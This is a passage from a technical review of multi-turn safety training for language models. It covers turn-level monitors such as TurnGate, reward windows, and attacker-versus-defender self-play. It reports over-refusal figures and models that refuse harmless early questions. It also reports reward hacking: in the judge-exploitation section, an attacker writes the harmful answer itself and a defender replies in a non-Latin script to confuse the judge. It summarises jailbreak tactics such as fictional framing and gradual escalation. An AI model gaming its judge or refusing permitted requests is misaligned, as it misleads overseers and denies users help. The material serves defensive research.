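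The reward resembles potential-based shaping, a standard way to give earlier feedback without changing which behaviour is best. Summed from turn t to the last turn N, the changes in harm collapse to

−1.5 · (Φ_N − Φ_(t−1))

because the intermediate scores cancel. Φ_(t−1) was already settled before the reply at turn t. If the final score Φ_N were replaced by a constant, the extra rewards would therefore add the same amount whatever the model did, and its best strategy would stay the same. La Malfa and colleagues prove this, but they point out that their own reward doesn't meet the condition, since it keeps the judge's actual final score.

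A larger departure is that they never sum the future rewards. Each reply gets only its own reward, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 on every turn. An early answer that makes later harm more likely is not penalised for that harm unless the judge counts the answer as progress towards it. The judge scores finished conversations, so its score may reflect that an innocent-looking answer supplied a missing piece. In that case, information about the future enters through the judge's score instead of the return.

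La Malfa and colleagues trained defenders built on three larger models together with simulated attackers, then tested the defenders against the untrained attacker. They averaged the results over three saved versions of each defender. AdvBench is a poor test of new goals here, because 475 of its 520 were in the training data. WildJailbreak is a better one:

- Qwen3.6-35B's ASR fell from 15.4% to 7.3%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%.
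- Gemma4-26B's ASR fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.
- DeepSeek-V2-Lite's ASR fell from 6.0% to 3.8%, a change that was not statistically significant for any of the three saved versions.

Qwen's result is a real improvement, though it came with some over-refusal. Gemma's is hard to call an improvement in judgement, since its refusals of harmless prompts rose by more than its ASR fell. Gemma did better on goals held back from the training set, where its ASR fell from 63.0% to 48.5% and its refusals rose by 5.8 points. These comparisons test the whole training procedure, so they don't show what the change-in-harm reward contributed.

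### Four signals from one conversation

An invented example shows how much the rules differ. In a four-turn conversation, the model gives some background, accepts a doubtful premise, provides harmful help and then refuses a further request. A second conversation is the same except that the model also refuses at turn 3. The judge gives the harmful reply a safety score of 0 and every other reply a 1. Cumulative harm after each turn is 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 in the first conversation, and 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 in the second.

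The table shows the signal for each reply in the first conversation, relative to the average of the two conversations. The calculation uses λ = 0.5, ignores helpfulness and does not divide by the standard deviation. The final verdict is −1 for the first conversation and 0 for the second.

| Turn | Reply | Last turn | Worst and average | Inconsistent turns | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
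| 1 | Gives background | 0 | −0.31 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 2 | Accepts the premise | 0 | −0.31 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 3 | Gives harmful help | 0 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.45 |
| 4 | Refuses | 0 | −0.31 | −0.14 | −0.50 |

The last-turn rule scores both conversations the same because both end in a refusal. Each of the next two rules penalises all four replies equally, and the penalty is less than half as large when the weights come from inconsistency. Only the change-in-harm rule singles out turn 3, but it penalises the refusal at turn 4 slightly more because the verdict on the whole conversation is applied to the last reply.

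If the harmful reply comes at turn 4 instead, the last-turn rule becomes one of the most precise. It gives that reply −0.5 and, if training updates only the last turn, gives the others nothing. The change-in-harm rule gives the same reply −0.95 because the verdict and the increase in harm now fall on the same turn. The other two rules still penalize all four turns.

In neither case does any rule single out turn 2, where the model accepted the premise, because both conversations contain that reply.

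## How many later turns the training signal needs

According to the review *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all software for training language models sets the discount factor γ to 1, and developers rarely try other values. This leaves little evidence on how many later turns a training signal should count. One of the few direct tests in safety work used TurnGate, a small model that checks each of a chat model's replies before the user receives it. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained TurnGate on the undiscounted sum of all later rewards. Another team then retrained it on sums of fewer later rewards.

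### The right turn to block

TurnGate reads the conversation so far, the user's newest message and the chat model's proposed reply. It either passes the reply or blocks it. After a block, the user gets a refusal and the conversation ends.

Shen and colleagues define the closure turn, t\*, as the first turn at which the proposed reply, together with everything the user has already received, would give a capable person enough information to carry out the harmful goal. They consider this the right moment to block, because blocking earlier cuts off a conversation that hasn't yet become dangerous and blocking later is too late. The closure turn depends on the replies as well as the questions, so the same questions might reach closure at turn 3 if the answers are detailed, but never if they stay general. Harmless conversations have no closure turn, written as t\* = ∞.

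Shen and colleagues' dataset, the Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID), has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. They took 400 harmful goals and 400 harmless requests from WildJailbreak and generated 20 conversations from each. In the harmful conversations, an automated attacker pursued the goal against GPT-5.2. After each reply, a judge model that was given the goal checked whether the attacker had enough information to achieve it. The conversation ended at the first turn where the judge found that it did, and they labeled that turn t\*. They then had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recheck these turns, and they verified that the information available one turn earlier was still insufficient. The harmless requests share much of the harmful ones' technical vocabulary, so a monitor can't do well just by detecting alarming words.

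Treating exactly one turn as correct is convenient but somewhat artificial because, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the closure turn can depend on what the attacker already knows and on which model does the judging. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) study AI agents that use tools, and they accept a block anywhere in a window from when the agent first commits to something harmful to when it carries out the overall goal. When two AI models labelled the start of the window in the same 40 transcripts, they picked the same message only 67.5% of the time. If MTID's labels are similarly uncertain, some of TurnGate's apparent timing errors are disagreements about the label.

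### Rewards for passing and blocking

TurnGate earns a process reward for each decision. The u's and c's are positive numbers that the developer sets.

| Decision | Before t\* | At t\* | Harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | +u_ben | −c_miss | +u_ben |
| Block | −c_early · (1 − φ) | +u_hit | −c_fp |

The term φ reduces the penalty for an early block that comes close to the closure turn. Shen and colleagues consider φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = t/t\* and φ₃ = (t/t\*)². If TurnGate blocks at turn t = 3 and closure comes at turn t\* = 5, these give 0, 0.6 and 0.36. With φ₂, the block therefore receives 40% of the full penalty.

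Training starts with supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the correct decision at each turn. Decisions with larger rewards or penalties get more weight. The next stage is reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations. The training signal for each decision is its own reward plus all later rewards.

Suppose all the u's and c's are 1 and closure comes at turn 4. A version of TurnGate that passes everything earns 1, 1, 1 and −1, so its decisions get sums of 2, 1, 0 and −1. If it had blocked at turn 4, the sums would have been 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first three passes were correct both times, yet they get two points less credit when TurnGate later misses the closure turn. (Actual training also normalises the rewards.)

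### How well TurnGate worked

The main score is the harmonic mean of two numbers. The first is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor passes in full. For the second, each harmful conversation scores 1 if the monitor blocks it at t\*, φ₂ if it blocks early and 0 if it misses t\*. A monitor that always blocks or never blocks gets a main score of zero.

| Monitor | Harmless passed | Blocked at t\* | Blocked early | Missed | Main score |
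|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, whole conversation | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 0.288 |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-4B, one label per conversation | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 0.568 |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 84.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 0.610 |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 0.699 |

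TurnGate stops about 82% of the harmful conversations in time, half of them earlier than necessary. Reinforcement learning cut the misses by 20 percentage points, but early blocks account for about two thirds of that reduction. TurnGate also blocks one in six harmless conversations, which would be far too many for an ordinary chat service, although these conversations are deliberately difficult.

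Over-refusal gets worse on subjects outside the training data. A version trained only on cybersecurity blocked 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations, compared with 2.6% for a version trained on chemistry. In live tests, an attacker that could adapt and retry succeeded 26% of the time in the first round and just under 68% within five rounds. The other defences did worse.

### Shortening the reward window

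Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested whether TurnGate needs rewards from all later turns. They trained eight versions from the same supervised checkpoint, with the same conversations, rewards and settings, and varied only the credit window K. K ranged from 0, where a decision gets only its own reward, to 6, and the eighth version used the full conversation. Every version could still read the whole conversation up to the current reply.

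TurnGate produces a blocking score between 0 and 1 and blocks when the score reaches a threshold. At the original threshold of 0.5, versions with longer windows generally did better. This is evidence for counting distant rewards only if a score of 0.5 means the same thing for every version.

A monitor that performs better at one threshold does not necessarily distinguish closure turns from other turns better. Suppose one monitor gives closure turns a score of 0.45 and all other turns 0.25, while another gives them 0.65 and 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the first monitor never blocks, while the second blocks all the closure turns and no others. The first monitor's scores are 0.2 lower, but it separates the two kinds of turn equally well and would match the second's performance with a threshold of 0.35.

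Calibration here means choosing a suitable threshold for each version. Wei and colleagues chose the threshold with the best main score on validation data, which they kept separate from the training and test data. They then used the same threshold for the final test. A threshold chosen on the test data can fit chance patterns in that data. In one of Pramod and colleagues' comparisons, timing scores fell by about 0.12 on average when they chose the threshold on held-out data instead.

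The chosen thresholds ranged from 0.343 for K = 0 to 0.463 for the full window. The table shows test results for some versions.

| Window | Threshold | Harmless passed | Blocked at t\* | Blocked early | Missed | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 (original) | 81.8% | 37.7% | 31.8% | 30.6% | 0.644 |
| K = 0 | 0.343 | 76.5% | 40.1% | 38.0% | 21.9% | 0.661 |
| K = 1 | 0.401 | 79.6% | 39.3% | 35.5% | 25.3% | 0.660 |
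| K = 3 | 0.401 | 78.8% | 39.0% | 37.7% | 23.3% | 0.661 |
| K = 6 | 0.438 | 79.0% | 39.5% | 37.3% | 23.2% | 0.664 |
| Full | 0.463 | 78.0% | 40.1% | 37.6% | 22.3% | 0.664 |

After calibration, all eight main scores were between 0.659 and 0.664, with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Moving the full version's threshold from 0.5 to 0.463 made a bigger difference than any change to the window.

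Two monitors could reach similar scores while ranking turns differently, so Wei and colleagues also used measures that don't need a threshold. One was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen closure turn scores higher than a randomly chosen turn of any other kind. It was 0.810 for K = 0 and 0.809 for the full window. Longer windows apparently moved the scores closer to 0.5 without making TurnGate better at distinguishing closure turns from other turns.

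After calibration, the full version blocked 22.0% of harmless conversations, up from 18.2%, because the main score gives equal weight to harmful and harmless conversations. A higher threshold would suit a real service, where nearly all users are harmless. Pramod and colleagues, for instance, allow false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts and look for the best detection within that limit. The AUROC results suggest that the window would make little difference at a higher threshold too, but they average over all thresholds, so they can't confirm this.

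The experiment used one random seed, and the test conversations come from only about 60 harmful goals and 60 harmless requests, so it could easily miss a real difference of about a point. The full version at 0.5 also scored 0.644, well below the published 0.699. Wei and colleagues trained for three passes through the data and Shen and colleagues for five, which may explain some of the gap. Neither problem makes it likely that long windows have a large benefit.

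The same reasoning casts some doubt on TurnGate's original gain from reinforcement learning. A lower threshold would also produce fewer misses and more early blocks, and nobody calibrated the supervised version for comparison. In Shen and colleagues' results, harmless conversations passed at almost the same rate as before, which suggests a real improvement. That rate fell by almost 4 points in the retrained version at a threshold of 0.5, so part of the retrained version's gain may only be a shift in the scores.

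### What changes with a live user

The experiment used recorded conversations, so if TurnGate passes a reply at turn 2, the user's message at turn 3 is whatever the recording contains. The later rewards then depend on TurnGate's later decisions and on labels that the pass didn't affect. Adding them to the signal for turn 2 mostly adds noise. The main exception is a block, which ends the conversation and gives up any later rewards. Long windows were therefore unlikely to help much.

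A live user reacts to what the model writes, so later rewards can contain information that the immediate one lacks. Two studies of helpfulness with simulated users found this information useful. *CollabLLM* (2025) trained a model to collaborate on tasks such as editing documents. Looking one to three turns ahead generally worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply, and two turns gave the best balance between performance and cost. *MICA* combined each reply's immediate reward with its later return. On a test of emotional support, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 84.2, compared with 78.3 when trained with a method that used the immediate reward alone. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 68.4 and 62.8. The two methods also seem to have normalised rewards differently, so the later return may not explain the whole improvement.

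Later rewards can still help a chat model when the user's turns are scripted. REFUEL benefited from them when the user's questions came from existing dialogues, probably because the model's replies stay in the transcript and influence what it writes next. TurnGate, by contrast, adds only a final refusal to the transcript.

Wei and colleagues also found that much of an attack's earlier history was unnecessary once the attack had been discovered, but a live defender faces the attacker during the search.

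MTID's labels also make short windows look better than they might elsewhere. The judge knew the harmful goal, and the harmful half contains only successful attacks, each cut off when it succeeded. The reward for a single turn therefore already reflects where the conversation was heading. Human labellers may have the same advantage. For *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), raters labelled each turn of 2,177 dialogues after learning what the attacker wanted.

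A developer who trains a model against a simulated attacker also knows the attacker's goal and could produce labels like MTID's, so a short window of later turns might be enough to teach the model when to refuse. If the developer had only a verdict on the finished conversation, the window would have to be long enough to connect that verdict to the replies that affected it. Labels like MTID's would be hard to produce for real users' conversations, because these usually come without a stated goal.

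This experiment differs most from training a chat model in that TurnGate chooses between only two actions. A chat model also has to choose between replies like the two in the first section's example, which look equally harmless at turn 2 but lead to harm 60% and 10% of the time. If closure comes at turn 5, both replies should pass under MTID's rule, so they earn the same reward. The training signal would need to cover at least three later turns to favour the safer reply.

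## Training against a simulated attacker

The simulated user who writes the later messages limits how informative a reward from those turns can be. Suppose a model can give reply A or reply B at turn 2. Each further message from the attacker has a 20% chance of drawing out harmful help after A and a 5% chance after B. After either reply, the conversation is more likely to end in harm if the attacker sends more messages before giving up.

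| Further messages | Harm after A | Harm after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 points |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 49 points |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 8 points |

An attacker who never gives up makes both replies look dangerous, so the reward barely distinguishes them and may push the model to refuse from the start. A weak attacker makes both replies look safe. If each message were a hundred times less effective, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 2% after reply A and 0.5% after reply B, and both rollouts in nearly every pair would end safely.

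A repetitive attacker is harder to spot, because its success rate can be high. If it always presents its requests as fiction, the reward reflects only which early replies leave the model open to that tactic. Many developers therefore train the attacker along with the model.

### One round of joint training

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes one such procedure. The attacker receives 96 harmful goals and writes 16 attacks for each. The current defender answers all 1,536 attacks, and a classifier judges whether each one succeeded. The attacker's reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 4 of the 16 attacks for a goal succeed, the standard GRPO formula gives each success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure an advantage of −0.58.

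The updated attacker then writes a new batch of attacks and trains again before the defender is updated. The defender trains on preference pairs, but only if the attacks have yielded at least four. Additional pairs rank the original model's answer to a harmless request above a refusal, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

In multi-turn training, the attacker would read each reply and write another message until it succeeded or reached a turn limit. The judge could then score each reply or the whole conversation.

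In the alternating schedule, one side stays frozen while the other trains. The side in training has a stable opponent, but it can overfit to flaws that will disappear when the opponent next trains. Simultaneous training updates both sides on every batch, so each side faces a current opponent. However, the two sides can cycle, with the defender learning to block one kind of attack while forgetting how to block another.

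How often training switches between the attacker and the defender may not matter very much. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared switching every 10 training steps with switching every step. The attack success rate on HarmBench was 4.9% with the longer interval and 6.0% with the shorter one. On all four of the paper's safety tests, the difference was within the variation between runs.

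### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Some of these methods aim for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* and proved that at such an equilibrium the defender scores at least zero on every prompt. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. Because the defender could always refuse, its overall score at equilibrium can't be below zero. If it scored below zero on any one prompt, the attacker could do better by switching to that prompt, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

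Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that this guarantee holds only on average. A defender that answered some prompt safely half the time (+1) and harmfully the other half (−1) would still average zero. They use a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. As long as each prompt has some safe reply, every reply the defender might give then scores at least zero.

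Both theorems define safety by the judge's score, so they can't rule out harm that the judge misses. Both describe a game with one prompt and one reply, so they don't cover how a defender's earlier replies shape a conversation. They also omit the KL penalty used in training, under which harmful replies become rarer but never impossible. Neither team shows that training reaches an equilibrium, and both acknowledge that reaching one exactly is impractical for large models.

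### Four versions of the game

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, it reasons privately, then rewrites a harmful or harmless request from WildJailbreak. As the defender, it replies once to the rewritten prompt. The attacker gets a reward if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request.

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the largest, the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks fell from 74.2% to 37.2%, while the AlpacaEval score rose from 36.9 to 38.1. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in supervised training on answers from the original model. Without it, the attack success rate fell further, to 27.2%, but the AlpacaEval score dropped to 21.0.

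MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. The attacker first learns 20 rewriting strategies from examples, and GRPO then trains the two models alternately. In training, the defender answers a single rewritten prompt, although Wen and colleagues call the framework multi-turn. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama-3.1 model with 8 billion. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 70.1% to 19.8%, while the AlpacaEval score fell only from 33.7 to 33.2.

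Surprisingly, a defender trained against a frozen attacker was safer on WildJailbreak than one trained with full MAGIC, which also trains the attacker. Attacks on it succeeded 12.7% of the time. But it answered only 81.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, against 94.5% for full MAGIC, and its AlpacaEval score was 23.5. On these tests, training the attacker made the defender more helpful and somewhat less safe.

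*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvGame, which also uses separate models but updates them simultaneously. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two alternative replies to each. A judge picks the better of two options instead of assigning scores, and both models learn from these preferences with a variant of DPO. Here too, each conversation ends after one reply.

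AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. The game is not zero-sum, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. In a zero-sum version, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal.

On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 69.6% to 8.5% and raised the score on Arena-Hard, a test of general helpfulness, from 55.5 to 61.3. With a frozen attacker, attack success was 16.6%, so training the attacker improved safety here. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the model answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%.

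Bullwinkel and colleagues' method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker on single prompts and can then move it on to conversations of up to three turns, in which it reads each reply before writing again. During the conversation stage, the defender is a frozen copy of GPT-4.1. The conversational attacker, which has 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 91.0% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1, compared with 79.5% for the single-prompt version. However, the defenders that Bullwinkel and colleagues report on trained only against single prompts, so they too replied only once per attack during training.

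The attacker's training also gives little credit to messages that prepare a later success, because it scores each message by the immediate reply, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. A separate score for how well the whole series of messages escalates partly makes up for this.

The defender, Qwen2.5-7B, became safer when its opponent was larger, but it also answered fewer harmless requests. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, falling from 73.5 to 73.3. The next table compares all four methods on this model, using disguised attacks and harmless requests from WildJailbreak.

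| Method | Attack success, before | Attack success, after | Harmless answered, before | Harmless answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% | 48.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% | 19.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% | 8.5% | 100% | 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% | 31.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% | 21.2% | 99.2% | 88.8% |

The original model is the same in every row, yet its attack success rate ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%. The studies used different judges, so small differences between methods mean little.

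### Attackers that repeat themselves

Rewarding an attacker only for success does not encourage it to find a second tactic once one works. AdvGRPO's attacker came to present almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried adding a bonus for less predictable wording. This lowered the overlap between attacks from 0.42 to 0.30 on a standard scale, but it also lowered attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the attacks still relied on a narrow range of fictional or professional settings. Another technique, which directly stabilises how unpredictable the wording is, had almost no effect.

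Training the defender at the same time can keep the attacker from relying on one tactic. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an attacker facing a frozen defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. But joint training doesn't always produce an attacker that works well against other models. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC's jointly trained attacker on four models it hadn't trained against. Its average success rate fell from 43.9% after 150 training steps to 14.3% after 300, compared with 33.5% for an untrained attacker.

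DACE rewards variety in strategy instead of wording. It divides attacks into 120 types, each combining one of 12 kinds of harm with one of 10 styles, and gives the attacker a bonus for using types that are rare among its past successes. Its attacker reached 67.7% on the same four models after 300 steps. It also used 88% of the types late in training, compared with 46% for MAGIC's, though the comparison isn't quite fair because DACE's attacker labels its own strategy, while MAGIC's attacks were labelled afterwards. DACE's attacks were spread only slightly more evenly over the types (3.46 against 3.38, on a measure with a maximum of 4.79), so it still favoured some types heavily.

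DACE also tries to stop the defender from forgetting old attacks. It stores successful ones and estimates the chance that each still works as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

where s counts successes and f counts failures. A new entry with one success starts at 2/3. Training replays attacks that probably still work, along with some whose status is uncertain. In each round, the old counts shrink by 10% by default, so evidence about an earlier version of the defender gradually loses weight.

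On Qwen2.5-7B, DACE reduced attack success on WildJailbreak to 6.8% while the model answered 99.4% of the harmless requests. Both results are better than MAGIC's under the same judge. The comparison tests the bonus and the replay together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Attackers that lose sight of the goal

Attackers can also drift from their intended goal, even when a rising success rate makes them appear to be improving. *CHASE* (2026) reports three rounds of joint training in which the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while the average rating for how convincing the successes were fell from 4.79 to 2.83 and then 2.38 out of 5.

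A simulated attacker can also drift during long conversations. *ADVERSA* (2026) found that an attacker trained on single prompts gradually took on the polite, cooperative tone of the model it was attacking. The researchers cut the limit from 30 turns to 10 and told the attacker not to mirror its target's tone, but it still refused to continue three times in the 10-turn experiment. They suggest training the attacker on long conversations and rewarding it for keeping to its objective. Without such training, the defender's early replies may look safe only because the attacker stopped attacking.

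Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO check that an attack keeps the original intent, but the attacker's reward in MAGIC and DACE does not include this check. Self-RedTeam gives a bonus for keeping the intent, and AdvGame never ranks an unfaithful attack above a faithful one. AdvGRPO rates faithfulness, adherence to the assigned strategy, and fluency each from 0 to 10, then multiplies faithfulness by the sum of the other two and divides by 200. An attack with perfect marks for strategy and fluency but only 2 for faithfulness therefore scores 0.2 out of 1.

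### Exploiting the judge

The attacker and defender can also raise their scores without getting better at their tasks. AdvGRPO's attacker sometimes wrote the harmful answer itself instead of eliciting it from the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the attacker's message a score of zero when its formatting suggests the attacker has done this. They also give the defender zero if it replies to an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, because such a reply might confuse the judge.

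AdvGame's preference judge seems to be a more general remedy. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each reply separately, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% and on HarmBench from 4.7% to 14.1%. The training curves had looked better with separate scores, which fits their explanation that the models were exploiting the judge. (The curves came from different judges, so they aren't directly comparable.)

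Testing with a different judge from the one used in training gives some protection against false progress. MAGIC and DACE both used the safety classifier Qwen3Guard for training and for their main tests. On plain HarmBench requests, Qwen3Guard put Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate at 25.0% before training, 1.9% after MAGIC and 0.9% after DACE. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were 25.6%, 13.4% and 12.2%, so the improvement was only about half as large. Exploitation of Qwen3Guard may not explain the gap, though, because Self-RedTeam trained with another classifier and shows a similar one, with rates of 4.7% under Qwen3Guard and 19.4% under GPT-4o. The two judges may just classify borderline replies differently.

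### Unseen attackers and longer conversations

Robustness to rewritten prompts carries over fairly well to other single-prompt attacks. PAIR repeatedly revises a prompt in response to the defender's answers, and AdvGame reduced its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 45.0% to 7.2%. Against GCG, which uses access to the model's internals to find adversarial strings, the rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%. DACE roughly halved the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, another automated attack, but the attack still succeeded 42.8% of the time.

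Longer conversations are a much harder test. The next table compares single-prompt results on Qwen2.5-7B with results for X-Teaming, which plans its attacks over several turns. The evaluation protocol is the same for all four models.

| Training | WildJailbreak, single prompts | X-Teaming, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 94.9% |
| Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 89.9% |
| MAGIC | 19.8% | 85.4% |
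| DACE | 6.8% | 79.1% |

DACE eliminated 90% of the successful single-prompt attacks but only 17% of the successful multi-turn ones. X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack, tries ten strategies per goal and needs only one to work, which raises its success rate. Even when each strategy is counted separately, DACE only reduced that rate from 50.7% to 37.5%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that training on single prompts narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Self-RedTeam did better in its own tests on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, where it reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 88% to 62%.

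MTSA, which trains the defender on conversations, had much larger reductions on unseen multi-turn attacks, but it used a different model and different attacks. AdvGRPO already has an attacker that adapts from turn to turn. Training the defender against that attacker, with everything else unchanged, would show more directly how much training on whole conversations helps.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

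*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained through this kind of self-play, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of this attacker in training every production model since GPT-5.2. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so the team trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

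GPT-Red's main purpose is prompt injection, in which text in a source such as a web page or email is meant to take control of an AI agent. But some of its training involves harmful requests, including conversations that the attacker steers over several turns before making the final request. The judge scores how close the defender's output comes to the most harmful possible answer. To avoid counting trivial successes, the team rejects attacks that already contain the prohibited material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation.

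The paper's robustness results for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, all concern prompt injection. In one test, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues give no success rate for harmful requests spread over several turns. They also don't say whether GPT-5.6 was trained on such conversations, or whether training rewards or penalizes a defender's earlier replies based on the final answer. They say that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and harmful requests, and that they plan to expand both.

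## Helpfulness, early refusal and over-refusal

A defender trained on whole conversations can avoid later harm by refusing either the harmful request itself or an innocent-looking question several turns earlier. Either refusal raises the return, but refusing early denies help to everyone who asks that question for an ordinary reason.

### When refusing the first question pays

In this example with invented numbers, an opening question leads to a harmful request in 30% of conversations. If the model answers the question, it earns 1 point in the 70% of conversations that stay harmless. In the other 30%, it has a 0.8 probability of complying with the harmful request three turns later, and it loses 5 points if it does. Refusing the opening question earns 0 points in either case.

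The expected benefit of answering is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The expected harm is 0.3 × 0.8 × 5 = 1.2, multiplied by γ³ because it comes three turns later.

| γ | Chance of complying later | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net value of answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.7 | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.7 | 0.61 | +0.09 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

In the first row, training favours refusal even though most people who ask the question are harmless. The credit assignment is correct, because answering loses more reward than it gains on average, given how the model behaves three turns later.

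Discounting makes answering the better choice once γ falls below about 0.84, but only because it undercounts the harm. The model still gives harmful help in 24% of these conversations. Improving the later reply is a better solution. At γ = 1, answering becomes the better choice once the chance of complying falls below 47%, and the lower compliance also reduces harm. It may therefore make sense to train a model to refuse openly harmful requests before penalising the replies that lead up to them.

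Early refusal can also be hard to undo. Suppose the model refuses this opening 95% of the time. In a GRPO group of eight conversations, there is a 66% chance that all eight begin with a refusal. They then all get a reward of 0 and provide no training signal. The model also rarely reaches the harmful request, so it gets little training in refusing it there.

The share of harmful conversations in the training data matters too. With 80% compliance and γ = 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if fewer than one in five conversations with that opening become harmful. Half of TurnGate's training conversations were harmful, surely far more than in an ordinary chat service. A model trained on such a mix could learn to refuse questions that nearly everyone asks innocently.

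A penalty for refusing harmless users discourages early refusal, as TurnGate's penalty for early blocks does. If the model lost 1 point for refusing in the harmless 70% of conversations, refusing would have an expected value of −0.7, and answering would be better at −0.5. However, the model would still comply with 80% of the harmful requests, so it would also need a better defence later in the conversation.

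### Judging each message by what came before it

Another way to protect innocent openings is to judge each reply only by the conversation up to that point. Miah, Anika and colleagues (August 2026), in *TRACE*, trained a defender this way. (Their method is unrelated to the search-agent method and the token-level defence that share its name.)

Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment. It lists signs of manipulation in the conversation, such as gradual escalation or an appeal to authority. It then describes a benign and a hostile reading of what the user wants and rates how plausible each is from 1 to 10. Finally, it gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. It answers fully at 1 or 2 and declines at 4 or 5. At 3 it gives a limited answer, so it doesn't have to choose between fully answering a doubtful question and refusing it.

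The training data consist of 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive topics. Miah and colleagues cut each conversation off after every user message and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each shortened version. A harmless opening can therefore get the label "allow" even if it comes from an attack. The reward compares the model's output with these labels, so later turns don't affect the score of an early reply, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

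Half of the reward depends on whether the reply suits the labelled action. Where the label is "allow", a flat refusal scores −1, the same as harmful content. The other half depends on how accurate the risk score and the listed signs are. A risk score one step too low gets twice the penalty of a score one step too high.

Miah and colleagues subtract the group average from each part of the reward separately, so that the parts stay distinct when combined. The result is the same as subtracting the average from the weighted total, because they don't divide by the standard deviation.

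The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The ASR is an average over seven multi-turn attacks, and the last two columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered fully. STAIR, the strongest of the earlier defences in this test, also trains a model to reason about safety, but on individual prompts.

| Model | ASR | PHTest answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
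| STAIR | 31.4% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| Miah and colleagues, supervised stage only | 29.0% | 85.8% | 94.4% |
| Miah and colleagues, full method | 14.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

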